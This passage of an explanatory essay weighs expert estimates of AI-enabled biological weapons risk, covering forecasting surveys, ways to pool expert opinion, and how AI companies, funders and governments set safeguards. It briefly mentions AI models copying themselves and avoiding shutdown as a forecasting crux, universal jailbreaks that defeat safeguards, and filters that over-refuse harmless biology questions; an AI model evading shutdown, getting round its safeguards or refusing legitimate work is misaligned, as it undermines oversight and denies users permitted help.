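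A better explanation is that the written test was a weaker sign of danger than the earlier panel had assumed. The two panels gave nearly the same estimates when the condition was practical success. The earlier panel put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and the later panel put it at 1.3% if half of the participants in a repeat of the Active Site trial completed the core tasks. They disagreed about what a high test score means. In early 2025, an expert asked to imagine a model that could troubleshoot as well as the best virologists may have pictured beginners succeeding in laboratories. By the time of the later survey, such models were in ordinary use and there was no visible sign of beginners doing so.

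The panel gave the 0.3% figure before seeing the trial's results, so those results can't explain it. At the time, panel members expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate. They thought the models were useful but still did not think the risk was high.

Safeguards may also explain part of the difference between the surveys. The earlier experts thought that protected models and mandatory DNA screening together would bring the risk back to 0.4%, and some companies had begun adding protections by the later survey. Some members of the later panel may not have known that models had passed the test.

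The Forecasting Research Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again. That would be the best way to find out, since it could compare each expert's new estimate with the one they had said they would give. Until then, the later figure deserves more weight because the experts who gave it were estimating the risk in a world that already had the capability, rather than imagining one. An outsider who moved from 0.3% to 1.5% because of the first survey should move most of the way back.

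### How much a mistake about AI can matter

The formula also limits how far ignorance of AI can distort an overall estimate. Suppose the capability means that half of novices succeed at the core laboratory tasks. The later panel put the risk at 1.3% in that case and at 0.3% if only 5% succeed. With those figures, the overall risk is 0.4% if P(capability) is 10% and 0.8% if it is 50%. A biologist who misjudges P(capability) by that factor of five is therefore wrong about the overall risk by a factor of two, and no error about AI progress can take the total outside the range from 0.3% to 1.3%.

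The middle half of the panel's risk estimates spanned a factor of 200. Different views about when AI will reach this capability can't produce such a wide spread, so most of it must come from the two harm terms, which depend on motives, accidents and how often outbreaks grow. Even if virologists forecast AI badly, as the asymmetry claim holds, correcting their AI forecasts would leave most of the disagreement in place. AI progress would matter more if models went far beyond the stated capability, for instance by running the laboratory themselves, because P(harm | capability) would then be much higher.

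### Breaking the harm terms into steps

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, divides the harm terms further. He considers only attacks by one person or a very small group, and multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could do the laboratory work
- the share who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory without being stopped
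- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

He rates the evidence on the number of people and on deaths as good, because statistics exist on degrees and on natural pandemics. He rates the evidence on laboratory skill, motive and the chance of an epidemic as poor.

The first five factors give a yearly chance of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning, and nobody takes countermeasures, the estimate rises to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Much of the uncertainty is about factors that both estimates share, so the considerable overlap between the ranges is not evidence that AI adds nothing. For example, if there are a tenth as many would-be attackers as Righetti assumes, both estimates fall tenfold and AI still multiplies the risk by about seven.

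Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and supplied their own values. Their medians were 0.1% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them. This supports Righetti's numbers less than it seems to, because the reviewers had seen those numbers in the report, and people tend to stay near a number they have just read.

A breakdown like this lets a virologist dispute the laboratory factor and leave motive to someone else. But multiplying the answers can give a very inaccurate result if the steps are related. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the trial's noisy headline result by noting that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. When the tasks are related, that is true only if the chance for each task is measured among people who have completed the tasks before it.

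In the trial, multiplying the completion rates for the three tasks underestimates how many novices completed all of them. In the internet-only group, 55%, 18% and 12% completed the respective tasks. The product is 1.2%, or about one person out of 76, but five people completed all three. In the group with AI, the product is 2.0%, or one or two people out of 77, but four completed all three. Presumably the same able and persistent people tended to succeed at several tasks, some of which require the same skills.

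Suppose an outsider had asked three specialists, one for each task, what share of novices would succeed, and all three had been exactly right. Multiplying their answers would have given an overall success rate for the internet-only group that was less than a fifth of the true rate. The outsider could avoid this error by asking each specialist what share of the novices who reach that step would complete it. The same problem weakens Olvera's argument that a long chain of steps makes success very unlikely, since anyone who has completed four difficult steps is probably better than average at the fifth.

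A list of steps also covers only the routes that somebody thought to list. Righetti says his model leaves out states and accidents. Technical steps are also easier to write down than social ones. International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* criticises many American assessments for focusing on narrow technical details and neglecting the broader social and scientific factors that affect terrorist threats. An analyst repeats that mistake by consulting five laboratory specialists about five laboratory steps and then estimating the motive term without expert help.

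### Two ways to average

People from the same field will often give different answers to the same part of the question, so someone has to combine them. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability p into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people, and converts the result back:

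O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O ÷ (1 + O).

Two people at the quartiles of the later panel would answer 0.005% and 1%. Their odds are 1 to 19,999 and 1 to 99, and the geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 1,407, or 0.07%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 0.5%, seven times as high, so the choice of averaging rule changes the answer by more than the fivefold difference that made headlines in 2025.

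| Two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% and 1% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 16% and 40% | 28% | 26% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two people is right, the other is wrong, and each is equally likely to be right. It is then the formula for splitting the risk in two, with "the worried expert is right" in place of the capability. The pair in the middle row comes from the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which favours the arithmetic mean. In its example, someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell which to trust.

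The geometric mean makes more sense if each person has part of the evidence and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It did slightly better than the arithmetic mean on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with an average error score of 0.116 against 0.122. Giving more weight to recent forecasts mattered more than the choice between the two rules. But that comparison included no probabilities below 1%, where most estimates for a large human-caused epidemic fall, so the result is little help here.

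The arithmetic mean is sensitive to very high answers, and the geometric mean to very low ones. Suppose nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 10%. The arithmetic mean is 1.1%, almost entirely because of the tenth expert, while the geometric mean is 0.16%. If the tenth says one in a billion instead, the arithmetic mean is 0.09%, but the geometric mean drops to 0.025%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other answers. The median stays at 0.1% in all these cases, so a crank can't distort it, but it also doesn't reflect the answer of a lone expert who knows something important.

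For a government deciding how much to spend on defences, the arithmetic mean is usually the better choice. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, so a 50% chance that the worried expert is right justifies spending money. This reasoning depends on the 50% being accurate. Averaging the most and least alarmed people in a field assumes that each has a 50% chance of being right, which may be far too high for both.

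An ordinary average lies between the lowest and highest answers, so it cannot correct an error that everybody shares. If all the answers are too high, the average will be too. For the novices with AI in the Active Site trial, the virologists' median forecast was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%. Pooling these gives 28% or 26%, depending on the rule, but the actual result was 5.2%. The pooled forecast was more accurate than the virologists' and less accurate than the superforecasters'.

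Some forecasters "extremise" the pooled odds by raising them to a power such as 1.5, which pushes the probability away from 50%. They reason that people with different pieces of evidence would be more confident if they combined their evidence. The adjustment is risky for rare events. With a power of 1.5, the 0.07% in the example becomes 0.002%, which is lower than either of the original estimates.

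### Cooke's performance weights

An organiser can test the experts first instead of treating them all equally. The best-known way to do this is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke introduced in 1991. Cooke and Colson (2015) outline the procedure in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer about ten "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will learn later. For each question, experts give three numbers, usually the values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

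The model scores each expert on calibration and information. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines the calibration score as a p-value. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the seed answers as badly as this one did, or worse. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrow, so an expert can't do well by giving enormous ranges. The weight is then

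weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

The organisers rescale the weights to add up to 1 and use them to average the experts' answers.

Calibration counts for much more than information in an expert's weight. If an expert is calibrated, the true value should fall below their lowest value 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above their highest value 5% of the time. An expert who answers ten seed questions, with one true value below the range, one above it and four in each middle interval, gets a calibration score of about 0.83 under the standard formula. A colleague whose ranges are too narrow, with three true values below, three above and two in each middle interval, scores about 0.002. To earn the same weight, the colleague would need an information score over 400 times higher, which doesn't happen in practice.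 Most of the disease experts who forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic in April 2020 gave ranges that were too narrow, so a test of this kind might have given many of them little or no weight.

Overconfidence of this sort is common. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) found that fewer than a third of individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. Combining experts' answers with weights based on their performance was generally both more accurate and more informative than weighting them equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies.

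That record makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results. A fairer test would use the questions of interest, but their answers rarely become known. Researchers usually set the weights with some of the seed questions instead and score the combined answers on the rest. In a study of whether Asian carp would become established in Lake Erie, performance weighting did somewhat worse on this stricter test than on the original one, but still beat equal weights.

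Organisations have used the method on serious questions, including in a World Health Organization study of food-borne disease that finished in 2016, which Cooke mentions in an article in the magazine Resources. But Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The hardest part here would be finding good seed questions.

Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on the twelve questions about the Active Site trial would give virologists very little say, even though all twelve tested much the same belief about beginners. It also would not have changed the risk estimate much. After the results came out, the median estimate was 0.10% among the 15 most accurate forecasters and 0.2% for the whole panel.

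A better design would weight experts separately for each term of the formula. Their weight on P(capability) would depend on their answers to seed questions about when models will pass particular tests, and their weight on what beginners can manage would depend on their answers to seed questions about laboratory results. A virologist who forecasts AI badly would then lose influence over the AI term but keep it over the laboratory term. No seed questions exist for a future attacker's motive or for events that almost never happen. Colson and Cooke acknowledge the general problem that people turn to expert judgement when other data are missing, which also makes the judgement hard to check.

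### Letting experts see each other's reasons

Averaging and weighting use the experts' answers as given. In the Delphi method, experts can improve their answers after reading each other's reasons. They take part anonymously, which is meant to stop junior members from following senior ones.

Boddie, Watson and colleagues surveyed 59 experts for *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015). According to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*, their opinions were quite diverse, and those trained as biological scientists often thought the use of biological weapons less likely than the others did. The study came out seven years before ChatGPT, when AI was hardly part of the discussion, so biologists' ignorance of AI can't fully explain why they are less worried than other specialists today.

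The larger panel that Saeri and colleagues ran in 2025 also failed to agree on priorities after three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, between 21.6% and 26.8% of members put each of the five leading risks in their top three.

When a Delphi panel converges, its members may have learned something, or they may just have moved towards the middle. In the institute's later panel, risk estimates varied much less in the second survey, after members had seen both the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The institute describes this as greater consensus, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the results and how much from seeing the other forecasts. The institute could have found out by showing half the panel only the results.

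Adversarial collaboration goes further than Delphi by having people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about an existential catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. They discussed AI in general rather than biology, and no comparable project seems to exist for virologists and AI safety researchers.

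The sceptics' median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. It is not clear that arguments caused even these changes, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI. Each group understood the other's case and could summarise it well, but they differed over deeper assumptions, such as whether the world usually changes slowly and how far to trust an argument with many steps.

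The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Good cruxes are rare partly because two people who agree on how likely each result is can't expect the result to narrow the gap between their estimates on average. Suppose a safety researcher puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 2% and a virologist puts it at 0.2%. Both think there is a 25% chance that a repeat of the Active Site trial will find a large effect. The researcher would raise their estimate to 5% if it did and lower it to 1% if it didn't. The virologist would move to 0.5% or 0.1%.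 The gap between them is now 1.8 percentage points. It would grow to 4.5 if the trial found a large effect and shrink to 0.9 if it didn't, so the average gap would be 0.25 × 4.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.8 points, the same as before.

The same holds for other numbers because, by the formula for splitting the risk, a consistent person's present estimate is already the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If two people agree on how likely each result is, neither can expect the result to bring them closer on average, unless it might reverse which of them is more worried. They need a question on which their predictions differ. Repeating the trial might not provide one, because the virologists' forecast of the AI group's success rate in the first trial was almost the same as the rate the trial's team had planned for.

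## How laboratories, funders and governments act on divided expert opinion

People who agree on the probability of a risk may disagree about how to respond to it. For example, two people who both put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% may disagree about restricting AI models because one cares more about open research. Both leading American AI companies have introduced safeguards while admitting they did not know whether their models were dangerous enough to need them.

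### When the disagreement changes the decision

The median expert estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study was a 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. That amounts to at least 300 expected deaths a year (0.003 × 100,000), but the total depends heavily on how bad the worst epidemics are. If one in ten of these epidemics killed 10 million people and the rest killed 100,000 each, the expected toll would be about 3,300 a year.

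A safeguard is worth having when

p × r × H > C,

where p is the yearly chance of the epidemic, r is the share of that risk the safeguard removes, H is the harm the epidemic would do, and C is the safeguard's yearly cost.

A virologist might be 90% sure that AI adds nothing to the risk, but think there is a 10% chance that filtering AI models' answers would remove half of it. On average, the filter would remove 5% of the risk. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths costs $1 trillion. A filter that costs $20 million a year then breaks even if the annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.04% ($20 million ÷ (5% × $1 trillion)). If the chance is 0.3% a year, this virologist should favour the filter despite thinking it will probably achieve nothing.

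A government that hears 0.3% from one expert and 3% from another doesn't need to know who is right, because both figures are above 0.04%. The disagreement would matter if a third expert said 0.03%. The argument also fails for someone who is certain that AI adds nothing, since r is then zero. They could still support screening DNA orders, because screening would also stop attackers who had no help from AI.

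Jassi Pannu, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, makes a similar argument in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. She thinks the worst case is worth preventing because people keep misjudging how fast AI improves, though she doesn't claim to know whether or when it will happen.

### What needless caution costs

A safeguard can do harm by preventing useful work. In the example, the filter prevents an expected 15 deaths a year (5% of 300). If it also delayed a treatment that would have saved 20 people a year, it would cause more deaths than it prevented, even though nobody could identify the people who died because of the delay.

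Filters inevitably stop many harmless users because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a model about biology means harm, and a filter stops 95% of those who do and 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would stop nine or ten dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi complains that Anthropic's Fable 5 hands users over to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

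False alarms also reduce trust. BioWatch, a US government programme to detect biological attacks on cities, often mistook natural microbes for weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) notes that these errors undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response.

Careless reporting can do similar damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, on AI leaders' private fear of a "killer pathogen", cites a 12% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, an estimate from Saeri and colleagues' panel. The article calls the pathogen scenario plausible but not likely, and it correctly includes biological weapons in that category. But a hurried reader could easily mistake the 12% for the chance of an AI-made epidemic by 2030, and may trust the next warning less if no epidemic occurs.

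### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, before it knew whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that level of capability.

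Anthropic says in its longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers thought it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before they became necessary. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

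Biosecurity specialists from SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and elsewhere advised Anthropic that AI would mostly help with long processes that require repeated conversations. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's safeguards on one question after another, and worried less about single facts that anyone can look up. The specialists could give this advice without agreeing on how likely an attack was.

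Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. In May 2025 the company announced that Opus 4 did not need Level 4 protections, but its policy did not publicly define them. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Outsiders still had no published standard for checking the company's judgement.

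By February 2026, according to Transformer, Anthropic was justifying Level 3 protections for a later model by the model's demonstrated abilities, though it was still unsure how test results translated into real-world uplift. That month it also adopted a new policy. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of an Anthropic system card (the safety report a company publishes with a new model), describes less emphasis on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can use more evidence, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a threshold.

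### How specialists judged an OpenAI model

OpenAI took a comparable step in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the model "High" for biological and chemical danger, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of this. The company reasoned that recent models had each improved only slightly, but that these small improvements could together cross the threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. OpenAI used the same precautionary rating for GPT-5.

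Three groups of specialists had examined the agent, and their findings were mixed:

- Eight people at SecureBio found it about as good as the earlier o3 model on most tasks, and better on tasks that required combining many sources. Two virologists among the testers spent about ten hours probing it and thought it offered a clearer path to harm than earlier models.
- Experts from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, found no significant help with designing new threats beyond what existing resources offered.
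- Seven invited experts spent three to five hours each with it. They thought it would help graduate students and others with laboratory experience most, and that its mistakes could still cost a semi-experienced person months of work.

None of these findings establishes that a novice could cause severe harm. OpenAI used the experts to learn what the model could do, then decided for itself how much doubt to tolerate. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the precautionary rating as good practice.

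OpenAI also had to deal with the shortage of people who know both fields. The company says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that most people skilled at breaking a model's safeguards can't judge whether its biological answers are harmful, and that most biologists don't know how to break the safeguards. It pairs the two groups for the most sophisticated tests, which is close to Ballantyne's advice to trespass only in collaboration. The company also admits that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

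### Tests and thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares the model with biologists on four tests of practical knowledge. The last column counts questions the model declined to answer as successes, so that refusals don't lead readers to underestimate its knowledge.

| Test | Threshold based on experts' scores | Astra | Astra, adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
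| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The choice of threshold affects the verdict. For three of the tests, OpenAI uses the score of an expert who beats 80% of colleagues. For the tacit-knowledge test, it uses a much higher bar, the score experts would get as a group if their most popular answer to each question were used. According to the 2025 system card, an expert at the 80th percentile scores 63% on that test, so Astra, which answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, would narrowly pass by the lower standard even without the adjustment for refusals. That adjustment is generous, because it counts all of the about 16 questions Astra refused as correct.

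OpenAI also tested Astra for the higher "Critical" level, mainly by asking it to predict unpublished laboratory results. The model fell short of the threshold on all four current tests. OpenAI set three of these thresholds partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them is difficult. Experts can say which scores would impress them, but they have no record of which scores lead to real danger. The experts in the 2025 forecasting study had a similar problem with the Virology Capabilities Test.

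OpenAI could judge hacking risk more directly than biological risk. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity after the model had, among other things, broken into a real browser and a real operating system under supervision. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test in biology, so biological risk ratings depend more on proxies and expert opinion.

Anthropic changed its terms in 2026. CB-1 now means significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 is a higher level. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges that the weaker Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons, but is unsure how much the model might speed up experts.

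MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic's assessment of the model focuses on whether it could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. This shift towards experts makes working virologists more useful as judges, because they know what would save an expert time. The reviewers know of no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026, and they want third parties to develop some and assess the risk independently.

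### What official and collective bodies concluded

The bodies that brought specialists together mostly agreed on the direction of the risk but avoided estimating its size. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, found that AI was "lowering some barriers" to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic quoted those words when it introduced its stricter protections.

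According to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found in their 2025 report that AI does not remove the physical difficulty of producing and testing a pathogen. They also found little good data linking a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Neither finding contradicts the *International AI Safety Report*.

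The AIxBio Global Forum works on risks where AI and biology meet. Its joint *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, published in July 2025, warns that AI could both make it easier to cause harm with biology and increase the worst harm possible. The signatories think that without guardrails, AI-assisted design of pathogens worse than natural ones could be feasible within a few years, though they call the timing uncertain. They give no probability, so someone who puts the yearly risk at 0.1% could sign alongside someone who puts it at 5%.

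The published list has 40 names, including the geneticist George Church, the virologist Oyewale Tomori, a former prime minister of New Zealand, an Anthropic employee and an employee of a company that sells synthetic DNA. The group is broader than AI safety researchers or virologists alone. But an outsider should not count it as independent of the other warnings, because Bengio, Dan Hendrycks, Kevin Esvelt and Steph Guerra all signed it and have warned about the danger elsewhere. Two signatories also work for NTI, which hosts the forum's website.

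The Federation of American Scientists brought the two communities together in Washington in June 2025. More than 50 people from universities, companies and government attended, including staff from two congressional offices. Some emphasised that chatbots could help more people attempt dangerous work, while others cautioned that the need for tacit knowledge and the variability of experiments still make biology hard. The organisers concluded that policymakers should avoid overconfidence in either direction, because impressive answers from a model may not lead to practical success and the current obstacles may not last.

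Participants also worried about outdated evidence. One noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Yet many thought that governments and companies could reduce the risk immediately through layered defences such as safeguards on models, DNA screening, disease surveillance and preparation for outbreaks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the event. Its funding is a reason to check whether sceptics were left out, though the published findings do include sceptical views.

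Agreement among experts has not produced a law on DNA screening in the United States. Transformer reports that President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump rescinded that order before the rule took effect. His replacement order would have covered other researchers too, but the government missed the deadline for the new framework. Two senators introduced a bill on screening in early 2026. Divided expert opinion does not easily explain the delay, since specialists who disagree about chatbots often agree about screening.

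### What a donor has to believe

Philanthropists can act on a minority view without persuading a legislature. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest private funders of work on catastrophic epidemics. If the Forum post is right that very few experts worry about engineered pandemics, part of this spending is based on a fringe concern.

One reply is that nobody has measured how common the concern is, and it is clearly not fringe among the specialists who signed the forum's statement. A stronger reply is that donors aim to find neglected work that would do a lot of good, which doesn't require most experts to share the worry. This second reply depends on how large the epidemics might be.

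For example, a $50 million programme might reduce a 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic by one-hundredth for ten years. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the programme would save 30 expected lives, at about $1.7 million each. A rich country's government might accept that price, but a donor who could save a life for about $5,000 by paying for malaria nets should not. If the average epidemic killed 100 million people, the cost would fall to about $1,700 per life, and the programme would be a better choice than the nets.

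The case for funding such work ahead of global health therefore depends mostly on rare, enormous epidemics, which is where the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed most. A virologist who accepts the 0.3% could reasonably oppose the spending because they think an engineered virus could not kill on that scale. Projects such as cleaner indoor air are easier to justify because they would also reduce ordinary illness.

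A large donor can also affect which experts an outsider hears from. Organisations that depend on donors who fear catastrophe are likely to hire researchers who share that fear, and those researchers then appear in surveys, on panels and among the signatories of statements. Their work may be excellent, but the number of researchers a donor supports is not evidence that the donor is right.

### The biologists' dispute over data and models

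In 2026 more than 100 researchers endorsed a proposal to restrict access to a narrow band of biological data. The proposal, which Pannu co-wrote, would keep most data open. It would restrict datasets that link viruses' genes to traits such as how easily they spread or evade immunity, because a model trained on these datasets could make dangerous viruses easier to design. Legitimate researchers would still get access, and governments would regularly review the restrictions.

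The proposal is mainly about specialised models trained on DNA and similar data, not chatbots. Some developers already leave data on viruses out of their training sets. But Rosetta Commons reports that other researchers have restored the missing abilities by training the models further on public data. If anyone can do this, leaving the data out achieves little unless someone also controls access to that data. David Manheim would go further than the proposal. He told Transformer that developers should leave out everything on the microbiology of infectious diseases, which would make models less useful for some research but very hard to misuse.

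Opponents of strict controls argue that the same tools speed up development of antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. They also worry about scientists in poorer places, who rely on free software to study disease and may struggle to pass a vetting process designed for rich universities. Rosetta Commons represents laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, so its members have an interest in openness, but they also know firsthand what research the restrictions would hinder.

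OpenAI wants to restrict some uses of its models while giving defenders more access. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues for equipping responsible institutions with advanced models while the company develops safeguards. OpenAI sells such models, so the policy also suits its business.

The strongest argument for the restrictions is that nobody can recall a dataset once people have copied it, whereas a company can later loosen a filter that blocks too many questions. Delaying publication therefore has some value even for someone who thinks the data are probably harmless, as long as the delay does little harm. It could do a lot of harm if the data would help to develop a vaccine during an outbreak.

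The American government is also pushing for speed. Its Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets. Pannu says developers still have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so they have to guess. Virologists could provide much of that guidance because they know what each kind of data reveals about a virus, and they would not have to predict how fast AI will improve.
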